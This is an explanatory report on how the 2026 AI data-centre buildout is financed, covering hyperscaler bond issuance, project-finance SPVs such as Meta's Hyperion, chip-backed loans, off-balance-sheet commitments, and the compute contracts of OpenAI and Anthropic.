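Credit ratings loosely limit how much these companies can borrow. Rating agencies compare a company's debt with its earnings, and a company whose debt keeps growing faster than its earnings risks a downgrade. Many funds are allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds, so a company that lost that status would be shut out of the largest pool of lenders. Investors consider some hyperscalers much safer than others. In August 2026, five-year insurance against default cost 0.56% of the amount insured per year for Alphabet and almost four times as much for Oracle, according to Mint.

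Investors' caps on lending to a single borrower are a firmer limit. Suppose an insurer owns $100 billion of bonds and allows no company more than 2% of the total. Once it holds $2 billion of Amazon's bonds, it can't buy more, even if Amazon offers a higher yield. The cap comes from the investor's own diversification rules, so it applies even to a borrower that everyone considers safe.

The hyperscalers' new bonds must also compete for buyers with other companies' bonds. American companies issued $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, 29.8% (roughly $440 billion) more than a year earlier, according to industry figures that Brill cites. Bank of America counted $309 billion of AI-related investment-grade debt by August, compared with $136 billion in all of 2025. If the figures are comparable, AI accounts for at least two fifths of the increase, so the hyperscalers are largely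 competing with each other and their own suppliers. Brill writes that long-dated bonds were fairly scarce at the start of the year, until technology companies and companies funding mergers issued large amounts.

Companies can get around these limits by finding different buyers. By Brill's count, Amazon sold about $36 billion of its $99 billion of 2026 bonds in foreign currencies, and Alphabet sold about $35 billion of its $80 billion. A European pension fund that needs income in euros may not want dollar bonds, so a euro bond reaches investors that a dollar bond would miss. An issuer that needs dollars can convert the proceeds and avoid currency risk with a swap, a contract to exchange future payments, but the cost of the swap can cancel any saving on interest.

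Bonds with very long maturities attract other buyers, such as life insurers and pension funds, whose own payments stretch decades ahead. Google issued a 100-year bond in February 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). At a 6% discount rate, $100 repaid in a century is worth only 29 cents today, so the buyer is paying almost entirely for the interest. The issuer avoids having to refinance the debt in a bad year for credit markets, but it will still be paying interest long after today's chips have been scrapped.

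### How much did they borrow in 2026?

Published totals for 2026 range from $228 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they count different borrowers and different kinds of debt.

| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brill, late November | about $229bn | bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, in all currencies |
| EconoTimes, late November | $228bn to $296bn | bonds of the five hyperscalers |
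| Bank of America, August | $309bn | AI-related investment-grade debt |
| EconoTimes, late November | about $368bn | AI-related investment-grade bonds |
| EconoTimes, late November | $599bn | AI-related debt of all issuers, on one market estimate |
| Federal Reserve, October | more than $680bn | debt related to advanced computing |

Much of the difference between the hyperscalers' own bonds and the $368 billion figure comes from bonds issued by chip makers and other highly rated companies. NVIDIA alone has issued billions of dollars of bonds. The totals near $600 billion also include high-yield bonds.

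The Federal Reserve's figure differs from the $599 billion estimate in coverage as well as size. It includes public bond sales and Rule 144A deals, which companies may sell only to large institutions, but leaves out part of the private lending to data centres because it excludes private placements under another exemption, Section 4(a)(2). It is still more than five times the total for all of 2023 on the same measure, $130 billion. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that such borrowing now makes up nearly a third of all investment-grade issuance by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6% three years ago.

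Amazon reported in its accounts that it had raised $115.1 billion of long-term debt by the end of September, about $16 billion more than Brill counts in bonds for the year to late November. Bank loans might explain the difference. The best-supported figure for the hyperscalers' own bonds is around $230 billion, about a third of the Federal Reserve's total.

### Why the price of borrowing rose

The average yield on hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 rose from 4.75% in August 2025 to 5.7% a year later. Government yields rose from 4.31% to 4.65% over the same period, which accounts for 0.34 points of the 0.95-point rise. The other 0.61 points came from a wider spread over government bonds, because investors want more compensation for lending to these companies in particular. On $10 billion of new bonds, the full rise adds $95 million a year in interest, $61 million of it from the wider spread.

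The split is slightly imprecise because the bonds had a year less to run at the second date, while the benchmark was still a ten-year bond. The two parts may also have a common cause. Some investors blame AI borrowing for part of the worldwide fall in bond prices that took the 30-year Treasury yield to its highest level since 2007. If they are right, the hyperscalers' borrowing has also raised the government yield, and with it the yields that they and all other borrowers pay.

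At the end of November, Brill put the average spread on investment-grade bonds in the high 70s of basis points, and wrote that the heavy supply had not affected the broader market. Overall yields, near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade, still attracted buyers. These figures cover all investment-grade companies, so they can't show whether hyperscalers paid more or less than in August, but they suggest that investors have reacted to particular borrowers rather than turned away from corporate debt in general. The hyperscalers' August spread of 105 basis points was well above the November average, even though the group includes some of the most profitable companies in the world. However, Oracle raises the hyperscaler average, and the bonds' maturities differ.

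Even so, the higher yield adds little to the yearly cost of a site. If the overall cost of capital for Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion campus rose by 0.95 points, from 6% to 6.95%, the campus's yearly cost would rise by about 3%.

### Can earnings keep up with the debt?

Brill argues that the borrowing looks less alarming when compared with the companies' earnings. Since the end of 2024, hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion and their annual EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) by $323 billion. That is $1.13 of new debt for each dollar of new annual earnings, a modest ratio for a large company. He cites a projection that EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, more than doubling over that period. Invesco expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, so their borrowing needs could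 start to fall in 2028.

EBITDA makes this industry look more profitable than it is because it leaves out depreciation, the yearly charge for assets wearing out. A company whose chips last five years has to keep replacing them. In the twelve months to June 2026, Amazon had operating income of $93.7 billion and depreciation and amortisation of $75.2 billion, nearly half of the combined total. Brill's debt figure also excludes guarantees and leases that haven't started. Together with debt, these could exceed $3 trillion across AI infrastructure, according to the Federal Reserve data that Schroeder reports.

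Investors also show signs of tiring of the supply. Spreads have widened, and Brill himself writes that credit investors increasingly want faster repayment, finished projects instead of ones under construction, and stronger protection in leases and collateral. He is holding back cash because he expects AI borrowers to offer better terms later. His commercial interests are mixed, since Invesco gains if the bonds it already owns keep their value but also if new bonds become cheaper before it buys them.

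Official concern has grown as well. Ma reported that Federal Reserve staff were not yet worried about technology companies' debt in February 2026. In the Federal Reserve's survey of September and October, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. That risk includes cyberattacks and a possible fall in AI profits as well as debt, so the survey is weak evidence about demand for bonds.

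Bond buyers have lent more and charged more for it. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as in the second, and Alphabet raised $28.7 billion. The strongest hyperscalers are therefore paying more to borrow, but there is no visible sign that investors are limiting how much they can borrow. The test will come in 2027, when covering a $200 billion shortfall would require roughly as much new money as the hyperscalers raised from bonds in 2026, from investors who would by then be closer to their limits.

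### How shareholders restrain managers

Bondholders receive the same interest however well a data centre does, so they mainly need the company to survive. Shareholders bear the first losses if the data centre earns less than it cost. Comparing the two in August, Mohit Mittal of PIMCO said that many things would have to go right for hyperscaler shares to return more than 7% a year for a decade, and that lenders would do badly only if many things went wrong.

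Shareholders used to treat larger capex plans as a sign of future growth, but they reacted much more harshly in October 2026. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% the day after it announced its results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). This was the company's largest one-day percentage fall ever. Estimates during the day put the loss of market value at $480 billion to $511 billion, more than twice the capex planned for the year. Amazon's shares fell as much as 7% in after-hours trading after it reported its own cash outflow.

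Capex was only one of the causes. Alphabet had also missed profit forecasts and reported slower advertising growth, Amazon's sales outlook was slightly weak, and technology shares were falling generally. Even so, investors seem to be paying closer attention to how the companies will fund their plans. Manish Kabra of the bank Société Générale compared changes in the companies' share valuations with changes in the cost of insuring hyperscaler debt, which rises when lenders worry about default. The correlation was −0.29 over about five years but −0.49 from October 2025, so valuations have since tended to fall more consistently when that cost rose.

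A falling share price affects a company's managers even though it doesn't reduce the company's cash. Their pay and wealth are largely in shares. Employees are also paid partly in shares, so a lower price means the company must hand out more shares or more cash to keep its staff. At Amazon, pay in shares came to $19.3 billion in the twelve months to June 2026. Raising money by selling new shares also becomes more expensive. After the October fall, Alphabet would have to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same sum. Shareholders can in principle replace the directors, though the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold enough votes to make that very difficult.

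None of this had led the two companies to cut their spending plans by the end of October. Amazon kept its 2026 plan, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that capex would be "meaningfully more" in 2027. Alphabet also expects a significant increase. Microsoft lowered its forecast by only 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion, the day before Alphabet's shares plunged. Shareholders may still have kept the 2027 plans smaller than managers wanted, but outsiders cannot observe what the companies would otherwise have planned. Pressure over free cash flow also gives managers a reason to lease a data centre from a separately financed company, because the construction cost then stays out of the hyperscaler's own capex.

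## How is a data centre financed through a separate company?

A hyperscaler that wants to keep construction out of its own capex can rent from a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns one site and borrows against it. Under this arrangement, called project finance, lenders expect repayment from the site's income and can seize the SPV's assets if payments stop. Alphabet can sell bonds before it has chosen a site, but an SPV has little to offer lenders until it has a tenant, a power supply and a builder. The lenders' conditions therefore help determine when construction starts.

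### The lease comes before the loan

A site whose land, buildings and power equipment cost $9 billion would have a capacity of about 700 MW, based on Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $13 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing equipment. The tenant would install its own chips for around $19 billion.

The developer normally finds the tenant before seeking a large loan. Lenders want the lease to last at least as long as the debt, and they want the tenant to owe rent whether or not it uses the building. They also want the tenant to have an investment-grade rating. The hyperscalers qualify, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no public rating. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that such companies couldn't support financing on this scale by themselves. They need backing from a hyperscaler or another stronger company, as OpenAI has from NVIDIA at a site in Ohio.

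Tenants prefer leases of a few years because they don't know what kind of building their chips will need in a decade. Much of the negotiation is about who bears the cost if the tenant leaves early. The lease also sets a delivery date, and the tenant can often claim compensation or cancel if the building is very late.

The developer then transfers the land, the lease and the permits to the SPV. If the developer goes bankrupt, its other creditors can't normally claim the site. The SPV's lenders can't normally claim the developer's other property if the site fails, unless the developer has given them a guarantee. Lenders usually also take a pledge over the SPV's shares, so they can replace a failing owner without breaking up the project.

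### How much debt the rent supports

Lenders work out the size of the loan from the site's income. They divide the yearly cash left after running costs by a cover ratio, which gives them a cushion if income disappoints, and then calculate how large a loan the remaining payments could repay:

debt = (C / k) × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

Here C is the yearly cash available for debt payments, k is the cover ratio, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. Suppose the site has $1 billion a year available for 15 years, and lenders require this to be at least 1.3 times the yearly debt payments. Then at most $769 million a year can go to interest and principal. The owners keep the other $231 million if the cash comes in as expected.

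| Loan terms | Debt | Equity needed for the $9bn site |
|---|---|---|
| 6% interest, 1.3 times cover, 15 years | $7.5bn | $1.5bn |
| 8% interest, 1.3 times cover, 15 years | $6.6bn | $2.4bn |
| 6% interest, 1.5 times cover, 15 years | $6.5bn | $2.5bn |
| 6% interest, 1.3 times cover, 10 years | $5.7bn | $3.3bn |

A developer with $6 billion of equity could fund nearly four such sites on the first set of terms, but only about two and a half at 8% interest. If lenders require a slightly higher cover ratio, the number falls as much as it would with two extra percentage points of interest, and a shorter loan reduces it more than either. Tracking interest rates alone would therefore miss changes in loan terms that can limit construction just as much.

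Higher interest also reduces the owners' return. At 6%, they invest $1.5 billion and receive $231 million a year, a return of about 12.5% even if the site is worthless after 15 years. At 8%, they invest $2.4 billion for the same $231 million a year, and their return falls to about 5%. That is less than the lenders earn, although the owners take more risk. The site as a whole returns about 7.2% on its cost, so borrowing at 6% increases the owners' return and borrowing at 8% reduces it.

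The owners would need about 11% more income from the site, or $110 million a year, to get back to 12.5%. A hyperscaler could easily decide to pay that, because its chips at this site would cost about $4.6 billion a year at a 6% cost of capital and a five-year life, and the extra rent is small compared with the loss from leaving them in a warehouse. A rise in interest rates is therefore most likely to stop a site when the tenant can't afford a higher rent, or when the developer has already signed the lease and can't change it.

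### What lenders check before they release money

Banks often provide the construction loan. They typically sign once the SPV has title to the land, the main permits, an agreement for grid power or its own generators, insurance, and a builder who has committed to a price and a completion date. An independent engineer reviews the design, budget and schedule for the banks. The owners must also pay in their equity or back it with a bank guarantee. A missing grid agreement can hold up the loan, and an outsider could easily mistake that delay for a shortage of money. Some developers clear the land earlier with their own funds, but few can order the whole building before the loan is in place.

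Each month, the SPV typically asks the banks for a drawdown, the part of the loan it needs to pay that month's bills. The engineer confirms that the builder has done the work, and the banks check that the remaining money is enough to finish the site. Suppose the expected cost rises by $500 million halfway through construction. The banks can stop the drawdowns until the owners add that sum, a third more equity than they had planned to invest. If the owners don't have it, construction may stop even though the SPV has billions of dollars of unused credit.

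Interest accumulates during construction. A $7.5 billion loan drawn evenly over two years at 6% costs about $450 million in interest before the site opens, and the $9 billion budget has to include it. Each month of delay adds about $37 million in interest and postpones $83 million of income.

Lenders consider the site complete once its power and cooling systems have passed full-load tests and the tenant has accepted the building and started paying rent. Until then, they usually want the owners or the builder to promise to cover the cost of delays and overruns. Completion ends most of these promises and makes the SPV a much safer borrower.

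Banks generally want to be repaid within a few years, so the SPV replaces the construction loan with long-term debt, such as bonds or a private loan from insurers. The new lenders examine the lease and the first rent payments, and recalculate the loan at current interest rates. If rates have risen from 6% to 8% since construction began, the same rent supports $0.9 billion less debt than the SPV owes. The owners must raise the difference, persuade the banks to wait, or sell. Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. A failed refinancing leaves the finished data centre in place but uses up money that the developer could have put into its next one.

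Meta has a lease on a site of more than three gigawatts at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Banks are providing a loan of this kind, worth roughly $10 billion, for the developer Aligned Data Centers to build there, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. At $13 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and power equipment would cost about $39 billion, so the loan probably covers only the first stages.

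### Hyperion and El Paso

Two other Meta projects raised long-term debt before the buildings existed. Hyperion, a campus of about two gigawatts in Louisiana, has a budget of around $30 billion. At about $15 billion per gigawatt, the budget probably excludes most of the chips. Meta owned the whole project, then sold 80% to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, for about $2.5 billion according to Van Nieuwerburgh or about $3 billion according to the Wall Street Journal. Beignet Investor, a holding company for that stake, sold $27 billion of bonds to pay for construction. The El Paso project in Texas has a similar structure, with BlackRock's funds in place of Blue Owl's.

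| | Hyperion, Louisiana | El Paso, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Date of bond sale | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Amount | $27bn | $12.55bn |
| Borrower | Beignet Investor | Sopaipilla Investor |
| Majority owner | Blue Owl funds, 80% | BlackRock funds, 80% |
| Yield at sale | 6.58% | about 7.5% |
| S&P rating | A+ | A+ |
| Year of maturity | 2049 | 2048 |
| Meta's support | residual value guarantee | residual value guarantee |

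Hyperion's lease lets Meta leave early but limits the owners' losses if it does. Meta has agreed to five successive four-year leases, running from 2029, when the site should open, to 2049. At each renewal, it may leave one or more parts of the campus. The owners would then put those parts up for sale, and Meta would pay the difference if they sold for less than an agreed minimum, under a promise called a residual value guarantee. If the minimum were $20 billion and the buildings sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. Meta would be most likely to owe money during a glut of computing capacity.

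With this guarantee, bondholders can treat a series of four-year leases almost like a 20-year lease. S&P rated the Hyperion bonds one notch below Meta, even though debt pays for about 90% of the project. Meta's debt ratio, measured against the book value of its equity, was 25% at the end of 2025. The bondholders still depend on Meta's ability to pay.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the money for Hyperion directly at an interest rate at least one percentage point lower. The higher rate adds more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds, which Meta pays through higher rent. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet, which helps protect its credit rating and its high share price relative to profits. Accounting rules let it leave out both the future leases and the guarantee, although it will have to either renew the leases or honour the guarantee. Meta probably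 didn't need a separate company to build Hyperion, since it also sold $30 billion of its own bonds in October 2025.

Investors wanted a yield 0.9 percentage points higher on the El Paso bonds than they had accepted on Hyperion's nine months earlier. When the El Paso bonds were sold, Hyperion's were trading at a yield of about 7%, half a point below the new ones. So a little under half of the increase came from a general rise in yields, which had also affected the older bonds. Investors may have wanted the rest for taking on more debt that depends on Meta, although the two sites could also differ in ways that matter to lenders.

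The increase from 6.58% to 7.5% adds about $115 million a year to the interest on $12.55 billion. At the higher rate, the same rent over 20 years supports about 7% less debt. Meta went ahead anyway, and the Wall Street Journal reported that AI companies generally preferred paying more to risking a delay. Meta has told bankers and fund managers that it will need hundreds of billions of dollars for its AI infrastructure. At that scale, access to more kinds of lender could matter more than it did for Hyperion.

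### Debt secured on chips

Because chips may last five years, a 20-year bond would be a poor way to pay for them. Neoclouds instead borrow against the chips and a customer's contract together. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) buys the chips, and the customer pays into an account that the lenders control. The SPV pays running costs, interest and principal from that account, and the neocloud receives only what is left.

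In July 2025, CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan of this type to buy equipment for its contract with OpenAI. It is a delayed-draw term loan, so the lenders commit the full sum at the start and CoreWeave draws it as it buys the equipment. CoreWeave can therefore sign a large contract without having the cash to fulfil it. The loan is due in 2030, and its interest rate is four percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight dollar loans. The rate was about 8.3% at the time of the announcement.

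If CoreWeave drew the full amount at once and repaid it in equal yearly instalments over five years, it would pay about $660 million a year. OpenAI's payments would have to cover this sum as well as the electricity, the building and the staff. Because payments under the contract repay the loan while the chips are still fairly new, the lenders don't need the chips to have much value when the loan ends. They rely on OpenAI to keep paying and CoreWeave to keep the machines running. If either fails early, the lenders are left with used chips and a large unpaid loan.

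Chip makers reduce that risk by guaranteeing the chips' resale value, a practice the Federal Reserve describes in its November 2026 financial stability report, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). In the earlier example of an 80% loan, the borrower still owed 48% of the chips' price after two years, when a new generation had cut their value to 40%. If the chip maker had guaranteed 50% of that price, the lender would have lost nothing. But chip makers also release the new generations that make old chips less valuable, so a very successful new product could increase what they owe on their guarantees.

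These loans have become very large. SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI, raised $32 billion of debt in November 2026 to fund access to chips, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), which is more than Hyperion's bond sale raised. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said the same month that companies with weaker credit had faced much higher capital costs and were turning to more complex asset-backed loans, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. So some of them use this kind of debt because ordinary borrowing has become too expensive.

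### High-yield notes backed by leases

Developers without a strong credit rating can also sell high-yield notes and repay them from a tenant's rent. The interest rate depends heavily on who pays or backs that rent. In October 2025, the bitcoin miner TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of notes at 7.75% to build data centres in New York State. Its tenant was Fluidstack, a small cloud company, but Google had agreed to support part of Fluidstack's lease payments. A month later, Applied Digital sold $2.35 billion of notes at 9.25% for buildings in North Dakota that it leases to CoreWeave.

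Google's support probably explains much of the 1.5-percentage-point gap, though the companies and sites also differ. A better guarantor can therefore save a developer as much as a large fall in market interest rates would. Both sets of notes fall due in 2030, years before the leases end, so the owners will have to refinance whatever they still owe. If lenders are more cautious by then, the developers could struggle to raise money for new buildings even if their existing ones are fully occupied.

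### What the largest companies have promised to pay

The Federal Reserve's November report totals the commitments of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Oracle through the second quarter of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that these included more than $1 trillion of signed leases that hadn't yet begun and more than $2 trillion of residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. Under a take-or-pay contract, a customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the leases, "approaching" $1 trillion.

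The total of more than $3 trillion in Barr's speech of 16 November covers only obligations outside the seven companies' balance sheets, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Barr gave the companies' recorded debt separately, at an expected $800 billion or more by the end of the year, but Schroeder's report included debt in the total.

The Federal Reserve notes that these figures aren't directly comparable with debt, so they don't show that the companies owe almost five times as much as their recorded debt. It didn't discount the commitments, so it counted a dollar of rent due in 2040 the same as a dollar due now. In the example above, $1 billion a year for 15 years adds up to $15 billion, but discounted at 6% it is worth only $9.7 billion today. Guarantees overstate the likely cost even more, because the full amount would fall due only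 if the assets became worthless. Some of the figures cover energy contracts rather than data centres.

| Measure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, cited by Van Nieuwerburgh in March 2026 | about $970bn | hyperscalers' leases, $660bn of them off the balance sheet |
| Federal Reserve, second quarter of 2026 | more than $1tn | seven companies' leases not yet begun |
| Federal Reserve, second quarter of 2026 | more than $2tn | the same companies' guarantees and contract commitments |
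| Bank of England, November 2026 | more than $4tn | hyperscalers' total exposure, including debt |

Most of the apparent gap between the Bank of England's figure of about $4 trillion, reported by Bloomberg, and the Federal Reserve's lower figure is debt. Adding the $800 billion of debt and the $3 trillion of other commitments that Barr cites gives about $3.8 trillion, so the higher total isn't evidence of another trillion dollars of hidden commitments. The two central banks also cover different groups of companies, so their totals needn't match exactly. The Bank of England's figure is easy to confuse with a JPMorgan forecast of future borrowing that the Bank cited in September. JPMorgan estimated that companies would fund $4.1 trillion of AI capex with debt between 2026 and 2030, according to ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*.

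These commitments also make construction over the next few years less sensitive to changes in investor sentiment. Once a hyperscaler has signed a lease and the SPV has raised its money, neither can easily withdraw. Tighter credit would mainly affect sites that still need a tenant or a loan.

### Who holds the debt

Morgan Stanley expected private lenders to provide most of the outside debt. In 2025 it projected that meeting the hyperscalers' needs would take about $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside the companies, Van Nieuwerburgh reports. It expected about $800 billion from private credit funds and other private lenders, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance, which packages many loans and sells claims on their income. The bond forecast was far too low. In 2026 alone, the hyperscalers sold about $230 billion of bonds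 by Brill's count and more than $300 billion by Bloomberg's. Morgan Stanley later estimated that private credit would provide $700 billion for data centres between 2026 and 2028, according to ANI.

According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. Business development companies are investment funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. In *美联储重磅报告*, a summary of the Federal Reserve's report, 樊 (2026) reports that investors were withdrawing more from business development companies than they put in, and that the funds were still limiting withdrawals. Borrowing by the largest life insurers also remained high by historical standards. Data centres are not the main cause of either problem, but both could leave these lenders with less to lend to the next project.

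The largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure. That figure includes business with large technology companies, utilities and private credit vehicles as well as data-centre developers and SPVs, so losses on data centres would affect only part of it. The Federal Reserve considers the banking system sound, and its yearly stress test covers these exposures. But a bank that lends to a private credit fund is also indirectly exposed to the fund's data-centre loans, so a loss at one site could make several kinds of lender more cautious at the same time.

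### Faster construction or hidden leverage?

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that outside ownership gives the industry access to more capital. The benefit is clearest for developers with weak credit. Once a hyperscaler signs a lease, a developer with little income of its own can borrow billions of dollars, and the hyperscaler doesn't have to raise the construction money first. An SPV can also avoid the risk of a failed second funding round by raising money early, as Hyperion did when it raised most of its budget more than three years before its planned opening.

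It is less clear how much risk these deals spread. A stronger guarantee from Meta makes the bondholders safer, but it also means Meta has passed less risk to them. Such guarantees could help in a downturn, because companies with large profits would absorb losses that might otherwise ruin weaker lenders. But they also mean that the guarantors' exposure could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets show, according to the Federal Reserve, as quoted by Schroeder.

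Moody's and the Federal Reserve could both add up the commitments, and S&P took Meta's support into account when it rated Hyperion, but it is harder to find out who would bear the losses at a particular site. Barr warned that this uncertainty can make a sell-off worse, though he was less worried about direct losses because the debt behind the boom was still limited. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that banks may check data-centre loans less carefully if they intend to sell them on, and he cites early research suggesting that this has begun.

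SPVs probably speed up construction while lenders are willing, particularly for developers that couldn't borrow without a hyperscaler's lease. The case is weaker for Meta, which could have borrowed more cheaply in its own name. SPVs could also spread a slowdown more quickly, since many sites depend on the same few tenants and guarantors. The Bank of England warned in November that trouble at one company can affect financing conditions for similar projects. Bloomberg reports that the Bank also found some private credit funds had already become more selective about data-centre deals.

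## How do AI developers obtain compute they cannot pay for from revenue?

OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and can't yet borrow on the scale they need. They raise money by selling shares, sign long contracts for computing capacity, and leave their suppliers to borrow most of the money to build it.

### From share price to building site

In 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, according to Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter*. Deals of this kind usually work in four steps:

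1. Investors buy shares in the developer at a price that assumes large future profits. The developer gets cash, and suppliers see that it can probably raise more.
2. The developer signs a contract to pay for capacity over several years.
3. The supplier, or a separate company set up for the site, borrows against that contract to pay for land, buildings and chips.
4. The site opens. The developer trains and runs models there, and its customers' payments are supposed to cover the rent.

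OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's 2026 revenue. Oracle and its lenders are therefore relying on that revenue to grow or on investors to cover the difference.

A fall in the developer's valuation makes each step harder. A developer worth $1 trillion can raise $100 billion by giving new shareholders 9% of the enlarged company. If investors value it at $500 billion, raising the same sum takes 17%, and existing shareholders may prefer a smaller plan. If the developer has less cash to back its promise to pay, a supplier can ask for a deposit or a guarantor before it signs.

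Lenders then offer less debt against the contract. In the earlier project finance example, $1 billion a year of site income supported $7.5 billion of debt at 6% interest, with 1.3 times cover over 15 years. If doubts about the tenant lead lenders to require 8% interest, 1.5 times cover and repayment in ten years, the same income supports only $4.5 billion. The owner of a $9 billion site would then need $4.5 billion of equity instead of $1.5 billion, so it could build only a third as many sites with the same equity. With less capacity, the developer would also have less to sell, which could lower its valuation again.

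A downturn in the capital markets would take time to reduce developers' access to compute. A developer with cash in the bank can keep paying through a bad year, and while capacity is scarce, a supplier that loses a tenant can find another. The downturn would affect new contracts first.

### Revenue, losses and commitments

Anthropic's figures come mostly from the prospectus for its share listing. OpenAI is still private, so most of its recent figures come from documents it gave investors or from unnamed people.

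| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn (investor documents) | $17bn (prospectus) |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9bn before pay in shares (investor documents) | $0.6bn after pay in shares (company disclosure) |
| Annualised revenue | $50bn in October 2026 (unnamed source) | $81bn on 31 October 2026 (prospectus) |
| Compute spending ahead | $856bn for 2026–2030 (leaked July plan) | $900.9bn, some of it after 2030 (prospectus) |

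The Wall Street Journal saw the documents behind OpenAI's quarterly figures, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. OpenAI's pay in shares came to another $2.6 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, so its loss on Anthropic's basis was about $13.5 billion. The $50 billion figure comes from a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. It is plausible for a fast-growing company that had just taken in $10 billion in revenue in a quarter. The last figure OpenAI itself published, at the end of March, was $2 billion a month.

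In the last row, OpenAI's $856 billion is a spending plan that it can still change, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion consists of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's total falls due in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that about half of the total is due before the end of 2030. That leaves roughly $380 billion for the three and a quarter years after September 2027, or $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 44% from its October level to cover these payments alone.

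Most of the contracts are hard to leave. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* sets out the terms in the October version of the prospectus:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs to | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161bn | five-year leases | no |
| Google and other suppliers of its chips | $125bn–$150bn, estimated | delivery in 2028–2031 | not stated |
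| SpaceX's AI business | up to $121bn | 2029 | yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $115bn | 2033 | no |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | 2036 | no |
| Microsoft | at least $45bn | 2033 | no |
| Nscale | up to $45bn | 2033 | only in limited cases |
| Lambda | about $41bn | 2034 | partly |
| AMD | more than $20bn | not stated | no |

"No" allows exceptions, such as a default or a serious breach by the supplier. If Anthropic uses less than its minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

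The contract with SpaceX is much weaker security for a lender, because after the first months it guarantees only 90 days of rent, or about $9 billion at full delivery. SpaceX borrowed $32 billion for chips in November. Anyone relying on Anthropic's rent to repay that loan is also assuming that Anthropic will still want old capacity when newer machines arrive elsewhere.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose quickly over the autumn. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* put the total at $518 billion or more with six partners, based on a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. Tom's Hardware added up the October contracts and got about $782 billion to $807 billion. The increase reflects both new deals and wider definitions, since the October sum mixes firm minimums with upper limits and estimates.

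Anthropic says it commits to capacity so early because the supply of computing power limits its growth. It told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that capacity bought at short notice usually costs more. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use.

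### How OpenAI's compute plan grew

OpenAI had said it was committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on physical infrastructure "in the coming years", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. In February 2026, it gave investors a narrower target of about $600 billion of compute by 2030, although its internal forecasts were already higher.

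| Date of forecast | Compute spending to 2030 | Net cash flow, 2026–2030 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | not reported | about +$14bn | internal documents |
| Autumn 2025 | not reported | about −$69bn | internal documents |
| February 2026 | about $600bn | not reported | company statement |
| February 2026 | $665bn | about −$179bn | internal documents |
| May 2026 | not reported | about −$305bn | internal forecast |
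| July 2026 | about $856bn | −$278bn | leaked presentation |

The cash flows in the first, second and fourth rows are sums of the yearly forecasts in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which cites The Information. Within about a year, OpenAI went from expecting a small surplus over these five years to expecting one of the largest cumulative losses any company has planned.

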